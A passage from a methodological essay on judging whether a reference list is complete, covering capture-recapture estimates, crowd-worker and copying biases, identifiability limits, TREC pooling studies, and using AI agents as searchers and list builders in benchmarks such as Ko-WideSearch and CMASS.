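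For ice cream flavours, γ was 5.84 and the estimate never settled. There may be a very large number of flavours that only one shop sells. Trushkowsky and colleagues quote I. J. Good, who developed the theory with Alan Turing, on the same problem with species. In 1953 he doubted that it was usually possible to estimate more than a lower bound, because there may always be a very large number of extremely rare species.

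It was often easier to predict how many new items the next answers would bring:

| Set | Answers so far | Predicted new items in next 100 | Actual new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 150 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| UN members | 200 | 22.7 | 22.8 |
| Ice cream flavours | 1,000 | 17.8 | 30 |
| Ice cream flavours | 1,500 | 17.8 | 18 |

The first ice cream prediction was poor, but the second was accurate even though the total was still unknown. A museum team can use the same kind of prediction to decide whether to pay for another search. With the estimate of 5.4 missing museums and a coverage of 87%, the same formula gives about 2.3 new museums in another 23.5 finds, the length of an average annotator's list.

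### Busy workers and copied lists

Some of the errors came from workers who submitted far more answers than others. A worker rarely names the same country twice, so a very active worker can quickly add many singletons. With only one worker, every item is a singleton and the estimated total is infinite. In a simulation, this effect became small with more than nine or ten workers, which is more than most museum teams have.

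Suppose annotator D works an extra day and finds five museums that nobody else has. Singletons rise from 12 to 17, and Chao's estimate of the minimum number still missing doubles from 5.4 to 10.8, even though the team has just found five more museums. The higher estimate could be right if D has found a whole category that the others overlooked, but it could also just reflect D's longer hours.

Trushkowsky and colleagues tried two corrections. The first limited each worker to the average number of answers given by the ten most active workers. It removed the excess at random, up to 40% of that worker's answers. This reduced the early overestimates but tended to cause new ones later, because deleting one of two answers for the same country makes that country a singleton.

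The second correction limited only the singletons that each worker contributed, and it worked better. It greatly reduced the overestimates in two country runs with very active workers, though one run still had a small overestimate with the 40% limit. A team that uses such a limit should apply it only to the calculation and keep every qualifying item on the list.

Copying from the same web page has the opposite effect, because the repeated answers make the set look smaller. To detect copying, the researchers looked for workers who had given the same five or more answers in the same order, starting from the same position. They calculated the probability of this happening by chance if a few answers were far more popular than the rest, and assumed copying if it was below 1%.

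The test detected little or no copying for the states but some in every country run. In one run, copying affected about 20–25% of the answers without noticeably harming the estimate, perhaps because workers used different pages or started at different points. In another, it sometimes exceeded 40%, and after 600 answers the estimate was still 40 countries too low. The test can identify suspicious answers but doesn't correct the estimate, and it misses people who skip entries as they copy. A museum team that logs the source page for each find can check for copying more directly.

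### When false items look like missing ones

All these estimates assume that the items found are real. Chung, Krishnan and Kraska (2016), in *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)*, show what happens if a few are not. In their example, workers look for 100 duplicates among 1,000 pairs of database records. Each of 100 tasks shows 20 random pairs, and workers spot 90% of the duplicates they see. They then compare a version without false positives to one in which workers wrongly mark 1% of the other pairs:

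| | No false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct pairs marked | 83 | 102 |
| Total marks | 180 | 208 |
| Singletons | 30 | 46 |
| Estimated duplicates | 99.6 | 131 |

Each estimate is the number of distinct pairs divided by coverage. Adding 19 false pairs raised the estimate by 31, because most of the false pairs were singletons (pairs found by only one searcher). Singletons are the best evidence that more items are missing, but they are also the most likely to be mistakes. Chung and colleagues call this the "singleton-error entanglement".

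One correction ignores items that only one searcher found and treats items found by two searchers as if only one had found them. This helped in simulations where the errors were spread evenly, but it did much worse on real product listings once several workers had made the same mistakes. For a list of obscure museums, it would also discard most of the useful evidence.

Their main proposal estimates how many majority verdicts will change as more people vote. It was the most accurate method on real restaurant and product records, though it at first overestimated the errors in a set of home addresses. It relies on workers voting both for and against items they have seen, so a museum team could use it to check candidates but not for the original searches, where most blanks aren't votes against an item.

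Saracevic and Kantor's data show how much checking relevance matters. Applied to everything the five outside searchers retrieved, Chao's formula gives a minimum of about 6,960 missing items, compared with 2,390 when applied only to the items users judged relevant. The larger number is correct for the full set, but it includes items the users didn't want.

If a museum team can't decide whether four singletons qualify, it can report both estimates: at least 5.4 missing museums if all four qualify, and at least 2.4 if none do.

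## Does a flat curve show that the list is complete?

Suppose four more annotators join the museum team, making eight in all, and they find no new museums, but every one of the 40 museums on the list now has at least two finders. With no singletons left, the last annotator's average yield is zero, so the curve ends completely flat. Coverage is 100%, and Chao's formula gives a minimum of zero missing museums.

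To conclude from this that hardly anything is missing, the team needs four premises:

1. The annotators did not copy each other.
2. The later annotators searched as well as the earlier ones.
3. The team matched the entries correctly and made the right membership rulings.
4. The annotators had a real chance of finding every qualifying museum.

If all four are true, few museums can be missing. The team can check the first three mostly from its own records. The fourth is harder to check because it concerns museums that nobody on the team has seen.

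### Checking the first three premises

Locked lists make it hard for annotators to copy each other, but annotators can still copy from the same outside page. If they logged their sources, the team can count repeated finds of a museum from the same page as one find and redraw the curve. If many museums become singletons, the curve was flat only because annotators shared a page.

An annotator who adds nothing may also have been tired or unskilled. To check, the team can count how many of the museums found by the others the last annotator also found. Finding nothing new is a meaningful test of the list only if the annotator found many of those museums, say 30 of the 40, rather than just the eight famous ones. The museums that two or three annotators found are the most useful for this check, because anybody can find a famous one like the novelist's town house.

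Wrong merges and overly strict rulings flatten the curve by removing singletons. A second checker can recheck a random sample of the rejected candidates and merged entries without seeing the first verdict. If the team rejected 60 candidates and the second checker would restore two out of a sample of 20, the team has probably wrongly rejected about six museums. The second check won't reveal a mistake that both checkers make, such as misreading the rule.

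### Two worlds, one incidence table

A team that passes all these checks can still be missing a large part of the list. Suppose it has found 40 museums. Those may be all the museums that qualify, or there may be 25 more that are described only on pages in a language no annotator reads.

Those 25 museums are unreachable items, with a capture probability of zero for everyone on the team. They add no rows to the incidence table, so the table, the curve and every estimate based on them are the same in both worlds. But recall is 100% in the first world and 62% in the second.

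The table is equally likely in either world, so it is no evidence about which one the team is in. If the team thought before searching that it had a one-in-five chance of being in the second world, it should still think so afterwards. Hiring eight more annotators who read the same languages wouldn't change this.

The flat curve does rule out other possibilities. Suppose that the 25 extra museums are hard to find but reachable, and that the eight annotators find them independently:

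| Capture probability of each extra museum | Chance that all eight annotators miss one | Chance that they miss all 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | practically zero |
| 0.05 | 66% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 13% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The flat curve is therefore strong evidence that the list isn't missing a large group of museums that are only fairly hard to find. It is weak evidence that the list isn't missing a group that is almost impossible to find, and no evidence about museums that the searchers cannot reach.

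Language limits like this are common in research. Campagne, Roy and colleagues (2023) set no geographic limits in *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, but they screened only documents in English. For the review of low birth weight, Koivu and colleagues searched without a language limit but included only articles available in English.

Koivu and colleagues made language an inclusion criterion, so a study published only in Portuguese isn't missing from their list. A museum team can likewise include only museums with a page in one of five languages. This is honest, and it makes premise 4 easier to defend. But anyone who uses the list as a test must state the restriction in the question, or an agent that finds a museum with pages only in a sixth language will lose precision for it.

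### Why the counts set no upper limit

Unreachable items are an extreme case of a general problem. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it always predict different data. If the total number of items isn't identifiable, even a perfect record of who found what can't determine it.

The chance that exactly j of m annotators find an item with capture probability p, assuming they are equally skilled and work independently, is

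C(m, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(m − j)

Multiplying this out gives only powers of p from p^j to p^m. The expected values of f1 to fm are sums over all the items, so they depend only on Σp, Σp², and so on up to Σp^m. The total N is not one of these sums, because it counts each item as 1 whatever its p.

The sums set a lower limit on N, which can't be smaller than (Σp)²/Σp², by the same inequality that gives Chao's bound. But the sums set no upper limit. Adding 1,000 museums, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being found by any given annotator, would raise Σp by only 0.01. Eight annotators would find an average of 0.08 of these museums, so the table would very likely look the same.

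Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, concluded that the total isn't identifiable if capture probabilities differ, unless the analyst imposes conditions on them. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that the problem remains with very large samples, because reasonable models can predict nearly the same data from populations of very different sizes. He worked through examples in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (2004). His animals and trapping occasions correspond to items and annotators:

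| Annotators | How capture probabilities vary between items | Missing items per 100 found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Evenly spread from 0.0085 to 0.76 | 22 |
| 6 | Three groups, at about 0.16, 0.45 and 0.69 | 15 |
| 5 | Logit-normal distribution | 83 |
| 5 | Beta distribution | 156 |

The two models with six annotators predict exactly the same proportions of singletons, items with two finders and so on. The two with five annotators differ by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, yet one predicts nearly twice as many missing items as the other. (Logit-normal and beta distributions are both standard ways of describing probabilities that vary.)

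With six annotators, every item in either model has at least a 5% chance of appearing on at least one list, so excluding unreachable items is not enough to make the total identifiable. Link notes that analysts usually dismiss unreachable animals by saying they are estimating only the observable part of the population. That may be acceptable in a wildlife survey, but a reference list should contain everything that qualifies.

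Other statisticians replied that the problem is manageable. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, worked out when the total is identifiable within a given family of models. Link accepts that the total can be identifiable within a family, but the analyst can't tell from the data which family is right. Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argued that a different form of the likelihood, which includes the unknown total, overcomes the problem. Their later paper, *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2012), showed that the resulting estimates of the missing share approach the highest lower bound that the data can support, which is useful but doesn't rule out a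 larger missing share.

To set an upper limit on the total, the team needs a minimum capture probability that it can justify with evidence from outside the table. If every annotator has at least a 20% chance of finding any given museum, eight independent annotators find at least 83% of the museums on average, so 40 finds suggest a total of no more than about 48. With a minimum of 5%, the limit is about 119.

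### Lawyers who thought they had 75%

Items can also be very hard to find because nobody thinks of the right search words. Blair and Maron (*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, 1985) studied searches of almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into queries. The lawyers read the results and could ask for more searching as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found enough, meaning more than 75% of the relevant documents.

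The researchers then looked for what the searches had missed. They picked out parts of the remaining database that seemed likely to contain relevant documents, drew random samples from them, and gave these to the lawyers without saying where they came from. For the 40 requests they analysed this way, recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. These figures are maximums, because the samples didn't cover the whole database.

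The lawyers judged relevance well. On average, 79% of the documents the searches retrieved were relevant, and the lawyers were almost perfectly consistent when they unknowingly judged the same documents again. They got this result because they couldn't predict how relevant documents had been phrased. For one request about an accident, people who had been involved, and were perhaps to blame, had written of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there.

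For another request, the researchers followed a chain of names. "Trap correction" also appeared in documents as the "wire warp" and the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and the people who had tested it in another city called it the "air truck". The researchers spent over 40 hours on this chain and stopped only because they ran out of time. A modern search engine might connect "accident" with "difficulty", but probably not "trap correction" with "air truck".

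This study shows that searchers can be confident and badly wrong, but it doesn't directly test a flat curve, because nobody counted the new finds from a series of separate searches. The closest it came to using a second annotator was a small test in which the lawyers themselves searched again for five of the requests. They used the same method as the paralegals and also missed most of the relevant documents. Their average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, and the difference was not statistically significant.

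Blair and Maron's sampling is worth imitating. A museum team can't sample unfound museums from the web, but it can choose 30 towns at random and ask each town hall, in the local language, whether the town has a museum devoted to a writer.

### Fifty search systems and one odd one

The TREC evaluations resemble the museum team's protocol more closely, because their lists combine results from many search systems. For each topic, the organisers pool the top results from each system, often the top 100, and an assessor judges every document in the pool. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

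Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, examined the early pools and found that the number of relevant documents kept rising as he took more results from each system. Extending the trend from the top 100 results to the top 500 suggested that the pools had missed at least as many relevant documents as they had found.

He also tested whether the gaps made comparisons between systems unfair. For each system, he removed the relevant documents that only that system had contributed, then scored it again as if it had arrived after the judging. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports that this changed scores by an average of 0.5% on one collection and 2.2% on another. So the lists were far from complete but still good enough for comparing systems. A team with only one question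 could still miss a large share of the relevant documents, because the missing documents were "highly skewed across topics", according to NIST's summary of the study.

Zobel's test can't detect a weakness that all the systems share. If the systems all work alike, they find mostly the same documents, and removing one system's singletons hardly changes its score. Buckley and colleagues found an example in a collection of about a million news articles. Its pool combined 50 runs (a run is one set of results from one system), which the organisers considered unusually diverse.

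One run built its queries from words in documents that assessors had already judged relevant to the same topic in an older collection, instead of relying on the words in the topic's title. Of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool, about 405 were relevant documents that none of the other 49 runs had contributed. Its overall score was only slightly above the median, so it found these documents because its queries were different, rather than because it was much better. The other runs had mostly filled the pool with documents that contained the title words.

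Buckley and colleagues tried the same method on a collection of 250,000 web pages and found less than one new relevant document per topic. A new method can therefore also provide evidence that a list is nearly complete. One difference between the two collections was that assessors had judged 17.4% of the pool relevant for the news articles but only 4.8% for the web pages. If a large share of the candidates still qualify when a search stops, there are probably more qualifying items to find.

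*Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) uses a rule of thumb based on this idea, which treats a topic's judgments as complete enough if no more than 40% of them are positive. The news collection's average is well within that limit. The rule comes from simulations that left out some of the existing runs, so it can't detect a weakness that all the runs share either. The problem is worse in larger collections. *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics* found that the pools for ClueWeb, a set of much larger web collections, were too shallow to support measures that depend on recall.

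### Tests from outside the curve

Since the incidence table can't support premise 4 by itself, the team needs evidence that doesn't come from its own searches. Five tests are available:

| Test | What a bad result refutes | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a held-out list from an independent source | That the list includes all museums of the kind the source covers | Museums that the source omits too |
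| See whether annotators find known museums that the coordinator kept from them | That they could find museums like these | Museums that the coordinator doesn't know about |
| Add an annotator with an unused method | That further searching would add nothing | Museums that neither the old methods nor the new one can reach |
| Compare with an official total | That the list has the right length | Missing museums that false entries offset |
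| Invite challenges after publication | That the list is complete | Museums that nobody has reported |

For the held-out list, the team might use a literary society's printed guide, after checking the logs to confirm that no annotator saw it. Suppose the guide names 30 museums and all of them are on the reference list. If a share x of such museums were missing from the list, the chance of finding all 30 on it would be (1 − x)^30, which falls to 5% when x is 9.5%. The team can therefore be fairly confident that it is missing less than about a tenth of the museums of the kind that get into the guide. If the guide named only three museums, the same calculation would give a limit of 63%. If the guide names museums that are not on the list, the team should add them, but it will need a different source for the next test.

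Hidden known items show how well each annotator and the whole team search. The coordinator might choose ten obscure museums before the search begins and tell nobody about them. If the team finds only six, its list is probably missing more museums like the other four. The ten must be hard to find for different reasons, such as language, an unusual name or the lack of a website. Choosing them with the search engine that the annotators use would test very little.

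The most direct test of premise 4 is to add an annotator who uses a method the team hasn't tried, as the odd run in the news collection shows. In the second of the two worlds, one person who reads the missing language could find many of the 25 museums in a day, while another eight annotators like the first eight would find none. If the new annotator adds nothing, the team should again check how many of the known museums that person found, because a weak method would add nothing even if the list were incomplete.

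The usefulness of an official total depends on what it counts. If a ministry counts 47 writers' museums and the list has 40 for that country, the ministry may have included libraries or closed museums. Even if both numbers are 40, the list could include two bookshops and lack two museums. The team should ask for the names of the museums counted whenever it can.

After publication, a single verified museum missing from the list is enough to refute the claim that the list is complete, though not the claim that it is nearly complete. A lack of reported omissions is weaker evidence, since people who know about a missing museum may never see the list. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) distinguishes between the unjudged documents that a new system returns and the ones among them that turn out to be relevant. The team should likewise count as gaps only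 the suggested museums that turn out to belong on the list.

### Where a flat curve carries weight

For closed and well-documented sets, the team can check premise 4 rather than assume it. In the Korean election task, the known number of rows is enough to show whether the list is complete, and agreement between the annotators is then good evidence that they also copied the details carefully.

A set can be closed enough for a flat curve to suggest completeness, even without a published total. Suppose that a country requires every museum to register with a searchable public directory, and that a trial with known museums suggests each annotator has at least a 50% chance of finding any given one. If the annotators' misses are independent, the chance that eight of them all miss the same museum is at most 0.4%. In a country with 40 writers' museums, the expected number missing would be at most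 0.16. The team should then expect a nearly complete list and a flat curve, and a late singleton would be a sign that something is wrong.

A fixed document collection also has a boundary, even if nobody can read all of it. The TREC-8 collection, from 1999, contains about 525,000 documents. Its organisers pooled the top 100 results from 71 runs and had assessors judge 86,830 documents for 50 topics. Removing the relevant documents that only one research group had found changed scores by 0.8% on average, so the pool looked nearly complete. Many researchers still suspected that newer systems would find relevant documents the pool had missed, because neural networks trained on language can match texts that share few words.

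In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested this more than 20 years later. They took the top 50 results from three neural systems, two conventional ones and 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pool. Assessors judged the 3,842 new documents and found 158 relevant, with none for 18 of the 50 topics. These added only about 3% to the roughly 4,700 relevant documents already known. The system rankings hardly changed (Kendall's tau above 0.99).

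This is the best evidence here that a flat curve can correctly indicate a complete list. The neural systems weren't the strongest available, and Voorhees and colleagues hadn't adapted them to these documents, so better ones might have found more. But the original pool was deep and varied. It included 13 runs in which people had intervened, sometimes with long interactive searches, and such runs contributed most of the relevant documents that only one group found.

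## When the annotators are AI agents

All eight annotators in the museum search could be AI agents. Procedural independence would then take almost no effort, because the team can start each agent with an empty memory and log every query automatically. Statistical independence is harder to get, since the eight agents may run on one language model, or on several models trained on much the same text.

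### Several runs of one model

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of one agent on the same question can go different ways. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an AI checker looked for made-up statements in answers about heart disease. The researchers ran each of four versions of the checker three times, and an audit of what they flagged confirmed 59 cases. The last column below applies Chao's formula to the f-counts:

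| Version | Average run | Three runs pooled | Found by one, two and three runs | Total, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | 42 | 26, 11, 5 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 22.3 | 42 | 22, 15, 5 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 22.3 | 43 | 24, 14, 5 | 56.7 |
| 4 | 24.3 | 47 | 27, 14, 6 | 64.4 |

Together, three runs found about twice as many cases as one run. Three fully independent runs with the same recall would have found 43 to 47 cases, so these runs behaved almost like independent annotators. The estimated totals are also close to the audit's count of 59 cases, but the audit covered only what at least one run had flagged, so that count excludes anything that every run missed.

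*Spotlights* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Five identical runs of an agent looked for places in a software package that slowed it down. Their lists had 284 entries in total. Of these, 209 were for places that all five runs proposed, and only ten were for places that a single run proposed. The lists covered roughly 72 different places, and the average run found 57 of them. The last run added an average of two new places. This could mean that there was little left to find, or that the agent looks in the same places every time.

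*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps explain how runs can be independent of each other and still have correlated errors. Small models repeatedly made rough estimates of unknown quantities. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91. Subtracting the average error for each question and run reduced the correlation to between −0.01 and 0.03. The errors were correlated because the models were answering the same questions, not because the answers influenced each other. This is the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

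This suggests that a given model has some chance of finding each museum, and that each search run is a new draw with that same chance. More runs will eventually find the museums that have a reasonable chance of being found, but never those with no chance. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies capture–recapture to samples from models, acknowledges the same limit. Its estimates cover what the chosen sampling process has not yet produced, but exclude anything that no process could find.

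It therefore seems best to treat several runs of a model as repeated searches by one annotator. The team can give each run its own column to estimate what the model could still find, then merge those columns when comparing the model with others. This is the same crossed design, with models in place of sources.

Wong and colleagues also repeated runs when they tested agents in 2025. OpenAI's o3 got 4.5% of the tables perfectly right in an average run, and 9% in at least one of its four runs. Its row F1 averaged 34.0, or 44.1 counting only the best run for each question. They gave Kimi K2 up to 128 attempts per question. Its best attempts reached almost 80 on the score for single cells, but it still got fewer than 20% of the tables perfectly right.

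These results come from the best run, so they don't show what pooling can do. Picking the best run requires the reference answer, which a team building a reference list doesn't have. The agents' recall was well below their precision, so a union might have helped, but Wong and colleagues did not score one.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had got wrong, and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

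| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared origins. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Using a second model from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee independent answers.

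Newer studies point the same way. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though from earlier research rather than the same questions. In the study of rough estimates, errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59. If N estimates have correlated errors with correlation r, averaging them is only as good as averaging

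N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

independent ones. With N = 30 and r = 0.59, that is about 1.65. Thirty different models were worth less than two independent ones.

This figure doesn't apply to a union, because averaging relies on errors cancelling out, whereas a union includes the museum if even one annotator finds it. The figure is more relevant to false finds. Two agents can make the same wrong choice, just as two annotators can both list the same bookshop, so a second agent's mark adds little support to a doubtful item.

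Correlated failures also make voting less useful. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Letting five programs vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. Giving one model several differently worded instructions may therefore be a poor substitute for using several models.

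In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though some of those successes are probably luck, given 15 models and a few options per question. These results are another reason to pool the agents' finds and check them instead of voting.

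### What every model misses

For completeness, the important number is how many items all the agents miss. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the correlation between pairs of models can't determine it. Suppose that 40 museums qualify and three agents search for them:

| Found by | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent only | 30 (10 for each agent) | 0 |
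| Exactly two agents | 0 | 30 (10 for each pair) |
| All three agents | 10 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0 | 10 |

In both cases each agent finds 20 museums and each pair has ten in common, so every comparison between two agents gives the same result. But the first team has the complete list and the second is missing a quarter of it. The f-counts would mislead both teams, because the complete list has 30 singletons and the incomplete one has none.

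Chen also found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between each pair of models predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and I suspect that some of these problems have a wrong reference answer, since it's odd for 67 models to fail on the same one. Even so, adding models may not eliminate the shared misses.

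Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, is a closer parallel to searching. The study planted 150 errors in 30 Korean documents and pieces of code written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by the same model, in a fresh session, found 56 of the errors. One review by GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 were in both sets. The two-list formula estimates a total of 56 × 64/35 ≈ 102 errors, which would leave about 17 missing from the combined list of 85. In fact, 65 were missing. Because the two models found many of the same errors, despite coming from different companies, the combined list looked 83% complete when it was 57% complete.

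Using both models still found more errors than using Claude twice (85 compared with 64). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors on which they could be compared with the mixed pair, which found 82, and the difference was not statistically significant. The gain over Claude may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song also warns that nobody checked by hand the software that matched findings to errors, and that it may have undercounted the errors found in reviews written in English, as many of Claude's were.

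Search agents can differ considerably in which documents they find. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues pooled the results of three models that used the same search engine, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B, and found 3,456 relevant documents that their own pipeline had missed. Of these, 2,956 (86%) were retrieved by only one of the three agents. This share overstates how much the agents differ, because it leaves out many of the easier documents, which the pipeline had already found. But it does show that pooling agents can be worthwhile even when they share a search engine.

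### Ko-WideSearch: a second agent rebuilds the list

Two benchmarks from 2026 show how a team might build lists mostly with agents. For *Ko-WideSearch*, released in June, Jeong had a builder agent choose a closed set with an official boundary, write a question about it and search for every member. A second agent, from a different model family, then listed the members again using only the question. Jeong kept the table only if the F1 score between the two lists was at least 0.7. (Two further checks tested whether a model could fill in the table from memory, and whether a separate search gave the same details for each member.)

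The second agent is procedurally independent, since it never sees the first list. Using another model family also makes sense, because runs of the same model could miss the same members and still agree. But the threshold is low for a test of completeness. Suppose the builder lists 20 members. A second list of 20 passes if it shares only 14 with the first. A second list that contains all 20 and 17 more also passes, because F1 is 2 × 20/(20 + 37) = 0.702. The reference list could therefore lack almost half of the members even though the second agent had found them all.

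*Ko-WideSearch* uses the comparison to decide whether to accept a table, not which members to add. The threshold is only a minimum, and many of the 228 accepted tables may have matched perfectly, but it would still be better to investigate every difference and add the members that qualify.

Even perfect agreement between the agents wouldn't prove that a list is complete. Both searched the Korean web with the same kind of tools, and an official set often has one obvious page that lists it. If both agents copied from that page, their agreement shows only that they copied it correctly, and the list is as complete as the page. That is usually good enough for a television season or an election, but it wouldn't be for writers' museums.

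People can estimate how often the procedure fails by checking the accepted tables. Jeong had a native speaker check a sample for missing members, unclear boundaries and wrong details, but did not formally study agreement between annotators. Jeong describes the benchmark as verified by its pipeline, not by outside annotators. A larger check could give a better estimate of the risk. For example, if people thoroughly examined 60 randomly chosen tables and found no missing members, the team could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the accepted tables were incomplete.

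The tested agents' scores are some indirect evidence that the lists are largely complete. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged an F1 of 94.6 for finding the members, which would be hard to achieve if many lists had large gaps, unless it tended to miss the same members as the builders.

### CMASS: agents that try to prove the list wrong

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues took a different approach in *CMASS*, first released in August 2026 and extended in October. They adapted questions from earlier benchmarks, including 71 from *DeepSearchQA*, to a fixed collection of 553 million documents. For a question with a list as its answer, the procedure is roughly this:

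1. An auditor agent splits the question into its separate conditions. It searches for documents that list the members, for known candidates by name, and for descriptions of the category, and it examines the top 50 results of each query.
2. A hunter agent tries to refute any answer that passes. It looks for missing members, wrongly included ones and other readings of the question. It can use the live web for leads, but any evidence must come from the collection.
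3. If the answer has changed from the original benchmark's, or the question asks for a total, two hunters work by different routes. One starts from list documents and the other from named candidates.
4. A verifier agent reads the passages that the hunters cite and decides whether they really refute the answer. The first confirmed refutation allows one more repair, and the second removes the question.
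5. One of the paper's authors reviews the evidence and accepts the question, sends it back or rejects it. A fresh agent then checks most of the accepted questions again.

A failed search is evidence neither for nor against a candidate, so an agent can't drop a museum just because it found no page about it. A single unresolved candidate blocks the question, so the researchers have to find evidence, narrow the question or give it up. One question asked for the months between 2020 and 2023 in which petrol prices met certain conditions, but the table in the collection stopped in April 2023. The researchers shortened the period to 2020–2022, for which they could check every month.

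The audit found several faulty answers besides the missing Alcott brother and the omitted basketball player. A count of US states wrongly included Kentucky, and correcting this lowered the answer from eight to seven. A count of Margaret Atwood's Booker Prize shortlistings left out 2019. Of the 71 questions from *DeepSearchQA*, only 31 kept both their wording and their answer, and six had their answers changed. Many edits were needed because the collection lacked evidence, so not every edit reflects a mistake in the original.

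I think this is a better test of completeness than checking whether two lists are similar. A hunter needs only one verified missing member to show that the list is incomplete, whereas a similarity score can stay high despite that omission. But when a hunter finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the list is complete unless the hunter searches well. A team could measure this by secretly deleting a known museum from some of the lists and counting how often the hunters restore it.

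The agents also share a weakness. Their search engine for the collection ranks documents by matching words, so the auditor and both hunters could all miss a member described in unexpected words. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues acknowledge that their searches can't rule out unseen qualifying members, and that guaranteeing completeness would require checking all 553 million documents, which isn't feasible.

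### When the builders resemble the agents under test

Suppose that 40 museums qualify and one model builds a reference list of 30, all correct. A new agent based on a similar model finds exactly the same 30. An agent based on a very different model also finds 30 qualifying museums, but only 22 of them are on the list:

| | F1 against the reference list | F1 against all 40 museums |
|---|---|---|
| Agent similar to the builder | 1.00 | 0.86 |
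| Agent unlike the builder | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The two agents are equally good, but one scores higher because it misses the same items as the builder, while the other loses points for finding them. The evaluation is circular because it partly measures how much each agent resembles the builder.

Kim and colleagues found something similar when they used one model's answers to mark the others. Models less accurate than the marker scored too high, especially if they came from the same company. The scores of more accurate models were too low, because their correct answers counted as wrong whenever the marker's own answer was wrong. A reference list built by last year's model could make this year's best agents score too low for the same reason.

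Both benchmarks tested some agents that had also helped to build or grade them. GPT-5.4 helped to build and verify the lists in *Ko-WideSearch*, and Jeong also tested it. It came joint sixth of 20 at finding members, with an F1 of 89.0, so it had no obvious advantage, though it might have done worse on a list it hadn't helped to make. In *CMASS*, Claude models did most of the searching for supporting evidence and, sensibly, the tested models came from other developers. But GPT-6.1 Sol graded all the answers, including its own. It had to compare them with a fixed reference, which limits how much it could favour itself. The judgments on supporting documents have the usual pooling bias towards the agents whose results were pooled, of which there were three.

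Training data can create another loop, because a model that saw a published reference list in training may copy from it instead of finding the items by searching. Its search log wouldn't show this, and its agreement with the list would then be no evidence that the list is complete. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the exact answer to 90.1% of the 71 adapted *DeepSearchQA* questions when it could search, and to 70.4% without any tools. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues can't tell how much of this comes from general knowledge and how much from having seen the questions. Jeong gives out the evaluation data only on request, partly to stop agents from finding the answers online.

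A team can reduce the circularity by using builders from several developers and including people who search without AI. It can then apply Zobel's test to model families by removing the items that only one family's agents found and checking whether those agents lose their lead. This test won't reveal museums that all the families miss.

### People, agents and mixed teams

The price gap between agents and people may be smaller than it looks. In *Ko-WideSearch*, GPT-5.5 cost about $0.87 per table, and the tables average 64 cells, not counting the names. The people Wong and colleagues timed took 2.33 hours per table, but those tables average about 1,470 cells. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that is about three cents per cell for a person and 1.4 cents for the agent. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, and agents' prices change quickly. The expense of checking may matter more,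 because each additional agent brings false finds as well as real ones, and somebody has to judge them.

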